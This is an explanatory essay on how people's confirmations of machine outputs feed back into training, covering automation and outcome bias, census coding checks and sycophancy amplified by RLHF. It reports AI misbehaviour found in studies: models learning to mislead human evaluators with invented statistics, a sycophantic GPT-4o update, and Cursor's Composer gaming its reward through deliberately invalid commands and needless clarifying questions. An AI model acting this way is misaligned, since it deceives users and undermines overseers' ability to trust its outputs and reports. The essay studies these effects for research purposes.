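# Outcome bias and feedback loops when people confirm machine outputs

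## What happens when a person confirms a machine's answer?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on people to check whether their outputs are right. A radiologist accepts or dismisses a spot that software has marked on a scan. An office worker clicks "correct" beside a number that a program has read from a document. A paid rater picks the better of two chatbot answers. Organisations use these judgements to settle the case at hand. They often keep them too, because developers build machine-learning models from examples, and approved outputs are easy to collect.

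Confirmation is a person's decision to accept a machine's output as correct, whether or not the person checked it. A click after a minute of careful reading usually leaves the same record as a click after half a second.

### One figure, from proposal to training data

Suppose a firm wants a database of greenhouse gas emissions, which companies publish in tables inside their reports. Copying the numbers by hand is slow, so a model reads each table first and a person reviews the result. A label that a machine proposes for a person to accept or correct is a pre-annotation. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, built an experiment on this task, and one of their screens makes a convenient specimen. It shows a table from a company called Jelmoli with a column for 2019 and a column for 2020. Above the table stands the proposal: the 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, "according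 to the AI. Is this correct?" (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's value chain, business travel for instance.)

The 2020 column does hold 533. The model could instead have read the column to the left and proposed 869, the figure for 2019. Reading the wrong year is a common error in real machine-made labels of this kind. If the reviewer confirms 869, the following happens.

1. The model proposes 869 and the reviewer clicks "correct".
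2. The software stores the table and the number 869 as a pair, an input and its label. The firm now treats 869 as ground truth, the answer taken as correct when it scores outputs and reviewers.
3. The developer trains the next model on the stored pairs. Training adjusts a model so that its output for each input moves closer to the stored label, so this pair nudges the new model towards the wrong column.
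4. The developer tests the new model on other pairs from the same store. Wherever a test pair contains the same slip, a model that reads the table properly loses a point.

One bad pair among thousands does little. The trouble comes when a model makes the same slip often and reviewers often let it pass.

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs, once people accept them or act on them, shape the data that trains the next model. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes these loops using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time. A model takes features x and predicts an outcome y. When the true y is later known, developers can add the pair (x, y) to the dataset they use to retrain and re-evaluate the model. In lending, one of the paper's examples, y is whether the borrower repaid.

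The Jelmoli table never gets a real-world outcome comparable to repayment, so the reviewer's click is used as y. Because the reviewer had already seen the model's prediction when clicking, the label that is supposed to correct the model depends partly on the model.

Pagan and colleagues find that feedback loops can perpetuate or reinforce a model's biases but can also reduce them. A reviewer who changes 869 to 533 gives the next model a better example than the current model produced. The outcome depends on how often reviewers make such corrections.

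### Deciding, labelling and rating

People confirm machine outputs for at least three purposes, and the common phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish among them. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim point out in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the phrase sometimes refers to human oversight of a model's training and sometimes to oversight of a system already in use.

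In a working system, a person confirms an output to decide a case, such as whether to refund a customer, refuse a benefit claim, or call a patient back for a second scan. Accepting a wrong output harms someone fairly soon. The harmed person has a reason to complain, so the error has some chance of being discovered.

The consequences of a confirmation are less visible when the task is labelling data. The emissions reviewer makes no decision about Jelmoli, and no one with a stake in the answer may ever look at the label again. A mistake affects whoever uses the database or the next model.

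Rating answers is the loosest form of confirmation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. They commonly do this with a reward model, a second model trained on the ratings to predict which output people would prefer. A rater who prefers a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one has in effect confirmed the wrong answer. But the rating records only a preference, and there may be no single correct value to compare it with.

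One click can serve more than one of these purposes. If a hospital stores its radiologists' case decisions and later trains software on them, those decisions also become labels, and the hospital may not have told the radiologists about this use.

### The four results of a review

An output is right or wrong, and a reviewer accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible results. Beck and colleagues call accepting a wrong output "undercorrection" and rejecting a right one "overcorrection".

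Two rates summarise how well a reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Neither is very informative alone, because a reviewer can get a perfect score on either one without reading the outputs. Rejecting everything gives a perfect catch rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%, while accepting everything brings both rates to zero.

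Psychologists have long analysed tasks like this with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well a person can tell a signal from noise and how readily they report one. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use it in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* to model checking tasks in tests of how well people work with AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems for cues that something has gone wrong, and who may miss those cues because of a badly designed interface, too little time or poor training.

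Most organisations know neither rate. They know how many outputs their reviewers accepted, which is easy to mistake for the model's accuracy. If 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors and raise no false alarms, they accept 90 outputs, although only 80 are correct.

| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Rejected | 0 | 10 | 10 |
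| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The reviewers accepted 90% of the outputs, but only 80% were right. The firm can see how many outputs the reviewers accepted and rejected (the right-hand column, 90 and 10). It can't see how many were right (the bottom row) unless it gets the true answers from somewhere else.

Worse reviewing makes the picture look better. If the reviewers catch only a quarter of the errors, they accept 95 outputs, and if they catch none they accept all 100, while the model is still right 80 times. In general, if e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

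acceptance rate = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − c).

The true accuracy is 1 − e, so the acceptance rate overstates it by e(1 − c) − f(1 − e), the share of outputs that are missed errors minus the share that are false alarms. These two shares can cancel out. If the same reviewers also reject 10 of the 80 right outputs, a false-alarm rate of 12.5%, they accept 70 right outputs and 10 wrong ones. The acceptance rate then equals the accuracy of 80%, although 20 of the 100 judgements are mistaken.

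The accuracy of the stored data is a separate measure. In the table above, 80 of the 90 accepted items are right, about 89%. If the reviewers also replace the ten rejected values with correct ones, 90% of the finished dataset is right. This matches the acceptance rate only by coincidence. With a catch rate of 25%, the reviewers would accept 95% of the items, and 85% of the finished dataset would be right.

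The firm completes the feedback loop when it scores the old model against labels that the model produced and people reviewed. The model's answers match 90 in 100 of those labels, so the firm records an accuracy of 90% for a model that is right 80% of the time.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

A reviewer can pass the wrong 869 without being biased, by misreading the table or not understanding the rules. Every miss counts the same in the catch rate, whatever its cause. But psychologists have named several tendencies that make misses more likely or distort how people judge them afterwards.

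Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The European Union's AI Act names it in Article 14, which requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of the tendency "of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that it is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and that it was documented in fields such as aviation long before today's AI. They also warn that it is hard to prove in a given case, because for many decisions no one can establish what the unbiased answer would have been.

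Anchoring is the pull of a first suggestion, from a machine or a colleague, on a later judgement. Confirmation bias is favouring information that fits what one already believes and disregarding the rest. Despite its name, it is not specific to accepting an output. Outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision or piece of reasoning by its outcome.

The Jelmoli table can be used to show how automation bias, anchoring and confirmation bias differ. A reviewer who sees 533 in the 2020 column but clicks "correct" on 869 because they trust the system over their own reading shows automation bias. Suppose instead that the report gave only a bar chart, and the reviewer had to estimate the bar's height by eye. A reviewer who would have said 550 unprompted but says 700 after seeing 869 shows anchoring. A reviewer shows confirmation bias if they are sure that the company never cuts its emissions,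 find 869 under 2019, take that as support and stop reading.

Outcome bias can affect a judgment only once the result is known. Suppose a manager knows that a reviewer approved the figure 533 without opening the report. An audit finds that 533 was right, and the manager praises the reviewer's care. If the audit had found an error, the manager would have called the same approval negligent.

The manager's knowledge of how the reviewer worked matters in this example. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated outcome bias with medical decisions and gambles in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, but they point out that results are often fair evidence. If we do not know what a decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is a reasonable hint of a bad decision. Outcome bias occurs when the judge already has all the relevant information and the outcome still changes the verdict.

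Some writing on AI uses "outcome bias" more loosely to mean skewed results, such as a hiring tool that favours one group of applicants. The two meanings are easy to confuse because "bias" in this field often describes the output rather than the person judging it. Gautam and Srinath (2024), in *Blind Spots and Biases*, discuss the cognitive biases of people who label data, but define "de-biasing" as removing "undesired skews in the data and the model outcome". A skewed result is a different problem from a person's misplaced trust in a good result, and the two need different remedies.

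### Checking the clerks

Before software had a "correct" button, clerks checked answers on paper. Census forms ask people to describe their occupation in their own words, and someone has to turn each answer into a number from a standard list, which statisticians call coding. In the 1970 Swedish census, coding took more than 300 person-years, and temporary staff did much of it. The work was error-prone. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) reports that error rates of 10 to 20% for occupation and industry were not uncommon. Statistical offices therefore had other clerks check the codes, and they had to choose a method for checking.

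In dependent verification, the checker sees the code that the first clerk assigned and keeps or changes it. In independent verification, one or more other clerks code the same form without seeing the first clerk's answer, and a rule such as a majority vote decides the final code. A person who checks a machine's answer while seeing it is doing dependent verification. An independent label comes from a person who has not seen the machine's output.

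Dependent checkers, who see the code already assigned, miss many errors because that code sways their judgement. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that they miss half of the wrong codes. Evidence for this included a study of the 1965 census, in which three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of forms that had already gone through dependent verification. The researchers treated the majority code as correct, and an expert decided when all three coders disagreed. On an easy item, a person's relationship to the head of the household, checking reduced the errors in one subsample from 19 to 9, or by 53%. On the three-digit code for industry, it reduced them from 80 to 53, or by only 34%.

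Lyberg thinks these figures probably make dependent verification look somewhat worse than it was. When the three skilled coders split two to one, a clerk who sided with the minority was counted as wrong, although the case was plainly debatable. However, later experiments had similar results to the Swedish study. In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) report that control coders missed at least 50% of errors. People checking lists of housing units did much better and added 81% of the missing units.

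If checkers catch about half of the errors no matter who they are, an office will make fewer errors by having its stronger clerks code first and its weaker clerks check. Offices usually did the reverse, and managers resisted changing it. Lyberg gives the example of two groups, one that errs 20% of the time and one that errs 10%. If the weaker group codes first, 10% of the final codes are wrong, compared with only 5% if the stronger group does. For AI, this would mean that a better model improves the data more reliably than a better reviewer does, but only if reviewers of machine outputs are also that similar in the share of errors they catch.

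Independent verification finds more errors, but it costs more and takes longer. It can also produce wrong answers, because two careless coders who skip the same instruction can outvote a careful one, who is then blamed for an error.

Checkers who see the first answer can still estimate error rates about as well as those who work independently. *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) compared the two methods on the medical codes of American death certificates. The best measure of the clerks' error rate was 4.27%. Dependent verification gave an estimate of 3.67%, and a three-way independent system gave 3.75%. But the dependent checkers in this study knew that others would review their work, whereas in earlier years they had known that almost no one would. The rules for charging errors had also changed. Harris and French doubted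 that everyday coding could reproduce those conditions without losing the savings that make dependent verification attractive.

Beck and colleagues extended the idea from clerks to machine suggestions. A person who reviews a pre-annotation is also a dependent verifier. Clerks err in many directions, and Lyberg notes that their mistakes partly cancel out in overall totals. The machine case is harder because errors that come through pre-annotation tend to be more systematic, as Beck and colleagues report from earlier research. Agreement among reviewers, the usual test of label quality, can then mislead, because reviewers who all saw the same 869 may agree on it for that reason alone.

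## How do trainers' unexamined judgements become part of a model?

People who rate chatbot answers can all agree and still be wrong, like the reviewers who saw the same 869. They also have less to check against. The emissions reviewer could find 533 by looking one column to the right, but someone comparing two explanations of a tax rule may have only a few minutes and what they already know, so they pick the one that seems better. RLHF uses thousands of these choices to build a way of scoring answers, then trains a model to score higher. The training therefore rewards whatever made an answer seem better, whether that was accuracy, a confident tone, agreement with the user or a right conclusion reached by wrong reasoning.

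### From choices to scores

Developers start with a base model trained only to predict text and usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then take the model through four steps.

1. The starting model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater chooses the better one. The stored record holds the prompt, the answers and the choice, but usually not the rater's reason.
3. Developers fit a reward model to the choices. It gives any answer to any prompt a single number, the reward.
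4. Developers train the starting model towards answers with high rewards, and subtract a penalty for drifting from the way it wrote at the start.

Step 3 commonly relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to work out when raters' leanings end up in a model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

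probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 between the rewards gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it.

To fit the reward model, developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If raters compare the same two answers many times and choose A in a share p of the comparisons, the best fit makes the formula's probability equal to p. Solving for the gap gives

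r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Real datasets seldom repeat the same pair of answers many times, so the reward model learns patterns across different pairs. A preference that raters show on thousands of prompts can therefore raise or lower the reward for answers nobody has rated.

The penalty in step 4 is needed because a reward model is a poor guide to answers unlike those in its training data. Developers measure drift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence: for each answer the new model gives, take the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become, and average the results. Training then aims for the highest value of

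average reward − k × drift,

where k sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is known exactly. The ideal new model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward / k) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For any two answers,

new odds of A to B = starting odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / k).

### A 60% leaning

Suppose a question has a hedged right answer and a confident wrong one, and raters prefer the wrong one 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to these preferences scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Hiring more raters makes the estimate of this gap more precise but does not correct the raters' mistake. The standard error falls from about 0.20 with 100 comparisons to about 0.02 with 10,000, but both estimates centre on 0.41.

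Random mistakes shrink the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer without reversing it. Suppose every rater recognises the right answer but clicks at random one time in five. The right answer still wins 90% of the comparisons, and the reward favours it by ln 9, about 2.2. Personal quirks cancel out if they point in opposite directions, as when one rater likes bullet points and the next dislikes them, but a leaning that most raters share does not.

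If we train a model on that gap of 0.41, starting from equal odds for the two answers and with the drift penalty k set to 0.1, the odds of the wrong answer become e^(0.41/0.1). This is about 1.5 to the power 10, or 58 to 1. The result depends heavily on the penalty.

| Drift penalty k | Odds of wrong answer to right | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
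| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

With a penalty of 1, the model copies the raters' split. With weaker penalties it exaggerates the split, because training pushes the model toward the answer with the higher reward even when that answer's advantage is small. If the penalty is weak enough, raters who were wrong 60% of the time produce a model that is wrong 98% of the time.

The effect of training also depends on how often the starting model gives the wrong answer. The same training raises a 1% rate of wrong answers to 37%, but a 0.01% rate to only 0.6%. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters' leanings do little damage where the starting model already gives the same answer almost every time.

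This arithmetic describes an ideal optimum, which real training only approaches, and the effect of a penalty of 0.1 depends on the scale of the rewards. Real models also choose among far more than two answers, so average rewards can mislead. For example, a model might have ten ways of agreeing with a user's false belief and one way of correcting it. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. The average reward for the ten is slightly lower than the reward for the correction, and training with a very heavy penalty would make the model agree slightly less often. But if the starting model agrees half the time, using each of the ten answers equally often, a penalty of 0.1 raises agreement from 50% to 98%. Training drops the absurd answer and multiplies the odds of the other nine, a problem that an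 audit comparing only average rewards would miss.

### What raters have rewarded

Researchers have looked for leanings that raters share in real preference data, mostly in studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistaken belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had built from human choices about helpfulness. A language model described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated views. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from these features. On pairs held back for testing, it was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model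 trained on the same data, so the features captured much of what the raters responded to.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, with the others held equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, and truthfulness also helped. In the idealised calculation above, even a six-point advantage, or a 56% preference, becomes odds of 11 to 1.

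Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive replies that endorsed them. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant of the time, scored these replies above a correction with no explanation in 95% of cases. It usually scored explained corrections above the endorsements, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately severe because each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who compared the explained corrections with the endorsements mostly chose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and were rating replies to another person's question.

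The effect on trained models was mixed. When the researchers generated up to 32 answers to a prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, two of the three rose. The model was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed. Raters favoured both agreement and truth, and the details of the training determined which preference affected the model more.

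Trainers also tend to favour answers that sound confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers for overall quality and another to mark specific errors in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less, although a reader might care more about factual errors.

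The researchers then instructed models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, hid the instructions from the raters, and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful annotation of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers marked too few factual errors overall, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the careful annotation found fewer. Assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation alone cannot show which causes the other, but the experiment with hidden instructions suggests that tone affects how people judge facts. The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive was weaker, since it rested largely on one model, Llama 2 13B, which was more assertive than others of similar perceived quality.

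### More convincing without being more correct

If raters reward confident errors, RLHF could in principle produce a model better at getting errors past them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, models answered two-option questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for their answers. In the other, they wrote short programs. For the question task, the researchers trained models against two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

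The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten minutes per program, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. After RLHF, they approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The catch rates below cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

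| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 53% | 30% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 70% | 52% |

With the task-specific reward, the readers' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. The readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, so they had not become lazier. The trained models cited plausible but invented statistics and argued one side consistently, whereas the starting model had sometimes contradicted itself. Their programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to write.

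Researchers have often cited this as proof that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but the experiment had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never received the passages. The model in training could not find the right answers to these questions, and the reward model could not have recognised them, so training could only make the answers sound more plausible.

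Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the general reward model, a newer language model and complete passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault: about a third of its problem descriptions were cut short. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, acknowledges that this probably does not explain most of the effect in that task.

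The same version includes a reply from the original team, who argue that hiding the passage from the reward model was realistic because people with little time cannot check long documents against every answer. This is a fair description of much rating work, though the original paper did not present the experiment that way. It also limits the finding to models whose training rewarded plausibility alone. The catch rates show that people miss more errors from such models, but not how often this happens when the reward model and the model in training both have access to the evidence. The rerun suggests that, with that access, a reward fitted to ordinary preferences can favour the truth.

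### Measuring the amplification

Later studies looked more closely at how raters' judgements reach models. Shapira and colleagues added to factual questions either a user's hint that favoured a wrong answer or a user's objection to the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that gave in to the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers that gave in scored higher on average than the corrections.

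They then tested whether this gap predicts behaviour. For each prompt, they drew more and more answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of draws grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. Selecting for high reward thus amplifies raters' good judgement as well as their errors. It improved the answers on most of these prompts, so an average over all of them would hide the minority that got worse.

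Rater choices are probably not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 open models from five families at successive stages of training. The tendency to abandon a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every model that had gone through later training. That training includes both fine-tuning on example answers and preference training, so either could contribute. When the objection named a different answer, most of the models with later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

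The sizes of these effects are hard to compare across studies. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, and no study that tested whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models will be more sycophantic when trained on ratings from the users who asked the questions than on ratings from independent people. Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's false belief, and people rating answers to their own questions are especially exposed to the second problem. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, but it matters because companies increasingly collect ratings from the users who asked the question.

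### Users as raters

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

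The account is OpenAI's early diagnosis of its own mistake. It gives no measurements, and several things changed at once, so we can't tell from it how much of the damage came from the clicks. It is more informative about the checks before release. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users liked the new model in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Those tests rely on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same signal the update used as a reward, so a model that has learned to win approval will do well on them. The firm in the emissions example made a similar mistake when it scored its model against labels the model had helped to produce.

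*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers for a comparable experiment at Meta, which used the heart emoji that people can attach to its chatbot's replies. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers built a dataset of a million examples, in which they raised the share of hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. They combined this reward with separate ones for helpfulness and safety, and trained versions that gave the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

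Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. With the moderate weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness scores fell by 4%. With the heavy weight, hearts rose by 28%, from about 0.100% to 0.128% of replies, and helpfulness scores fell by 16%. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks.

Models trained to earn heart reactions also became more likely to say goodbye. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of replies from the version without the heart reward, 2.0% with a moderate weight on it and 2.8% with a heavy one. The last version sometimes said it turn after turn to a user who had not asked to leave. This happened because people often add a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Users were marking a pleasant ending, but training rewarded the farewell as if it had caused the pleasure. The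 error of judgement was made by the developers, who read more into the heart than any user meant by it.

Users often gave hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct, yet the resulting reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also tended to give proper refusals lower scores, because people rarely reward a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward instead.

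Programming tools collect a more direct kind of confirmation. Cursor, a code editor, suggests the next edit, and the user presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training on these decisions in a system that handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

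0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to show the suggestion only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of occasions to suggest something stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. That is a real convenience, but it does not reveal whether the accepted code was right.

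A developer's definition of acceptance can penalise checking. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method that records a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer reads the code for eleven seconds and then accepts it, the suggestion still counts as rejected in training. This rule favours suggestions that people accept quickly, which may be obviously right or may only look right at a glance.

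Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the work in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that AI Beat covered in March 2026 in *the agent learns to dodge*. They report that Cursor can release a version retrained on user responses as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

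Composer's developers also describe two ways in which the model learned to exploit its reward. Composer has to issue commands, for instance to read a file, and the developers at first discarded any training example with an invalid command. The model began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a bad score. It also asked needless clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The developers then counted invalid commands as failures and changed the reward for edits.

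Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder with real users, who are trying to get work done and will object. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a system that recommends videos, likewise argues that direct user signals are less open to gaming than a reward model's predictions. In its A/B test, training on user signals raised watch time by 0.61%, against 0.54% for the reward model. But those signals took viewing time into account, so the test largely measured what the training had rewarded. The argument is stronger for code. A programmer finds out that a suggestion was bad when the program crashes, whereas a chatbot user may never find out that a pleasing answer was false. An edit that survives in a project has also been tested to some extent.

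### Rubrics, training and written principles

These may be failures of management, since companies could tell raters exactly what to look for, train them, and write down how the model should behave. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, notes that clear guidelines can reduce bias, as can asking raters for their reasons along with their rankings. Gautam and Srinath recommend detailed guidelines, training sessions, and discussions in which raters compare their interpretations, but their literature review doesn't test these measures. They also warn that badly designed instructions can prime raters towards a bias.

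At least one study has tested rubrics directly. The crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive answers had a list of defined error types and had to mark whether each was present. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer to a different question, the crowdworkers rated it below the other answer on the screen over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked these misplaced answers as containing more factual errors, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. Their bad overall impression had affected their judgement of a specific error type. Hosking and colleagues think that better instructions, more examples and knowledgeable raters would lessen the problem, which is plausible, since their own careful annotation found errors that the crowd had missed.

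Training and incentives do not help much if raters cannot check the answers. Wen and colleagues screened their evaluators, gave them practice questions and paid them twice as much for a correct verdict on the reading task as for a wrong one. Even before RLHF, more than 40% of their verdicts on that task were wrong. A rubric does not enable raters to read a long passage in three minutes. There is much more reason to expect instructions to work when raters have the time, sources and expertise to find the answer.

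Written principles have a mixed record too. OpenAI's public Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update, but OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy before release. It concluded that stating its goals was not enough without evaluations to back them. Principles can do more when they are used to calculate the reward. Sharma and colleagues added a user's request for truthful answers to the start of every dialogue that the Claude 2 reward model scored. The answers selected this way were less sycophantic than those selected without the request. Both methods fell well short of a hypothetical judge that always prefers the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, with 4,096 answers to choose from, that judge would still have selected a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because sometimes no truthful answer was available. The original reward model did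 so about 75% of the time.

Developers can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest deduction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the 60/40 example, if the confident answer is wrong because it repeats the user's mistake, the deduction is 0.41, equal to the reward gap, and it lowers the odds from 58 to 1 back to even. But the deduction should apply only where the user's belief is false, so someone has to check those beliefs, which the original raters had not done.

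## What goes wrong when an answer is judged by its result?

Developers can avoid some of that checking by training on questions with known answers. A program compares the model's final number with an answer key, so no rater has to judge it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) points out, as a major limitation, that such training mainly teaches a model to reach the correct final answer, not to reason correctly on the way. A reviewer who sees a correct answer and approves the reasoning above it is also judging the answer in place of the reasoning.

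### The bypass operation

Baron and Hershey studied this substitution in five experiments. In the first, 20 students read 15 short medical cases and rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The researchers varied whether the operation succeeded and whether the physician or the patient made the decision.

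Students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Each student saw both versions of a case, and many said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect.

The third experiment used gambles so that the students could not credit the decision-maker with private knowledge, as they might have done with the physician. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel, and the students knew everything he knew. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing.

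In the last experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. A black card is evidence that the unknown deck holds few red cards, so switching was a better decision after losing the first draw than after winning it. Yet when the classmate won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

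Baron and Hershey also asked eight participants in the first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still rated successful decisions higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successful decisions higher.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient decided, the gap was 0.77. Most of these participants rejected the 1988 students' view that the outcome should not count. Only 44 of the 705 people who completed the survey said it probably or definitely should not, and even those 44 rated the successful decisions higher. If reviewers of AI outputs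 are similar, most will not think it a mistake to judge an answer by its result, and the few who do will still make that mistake.

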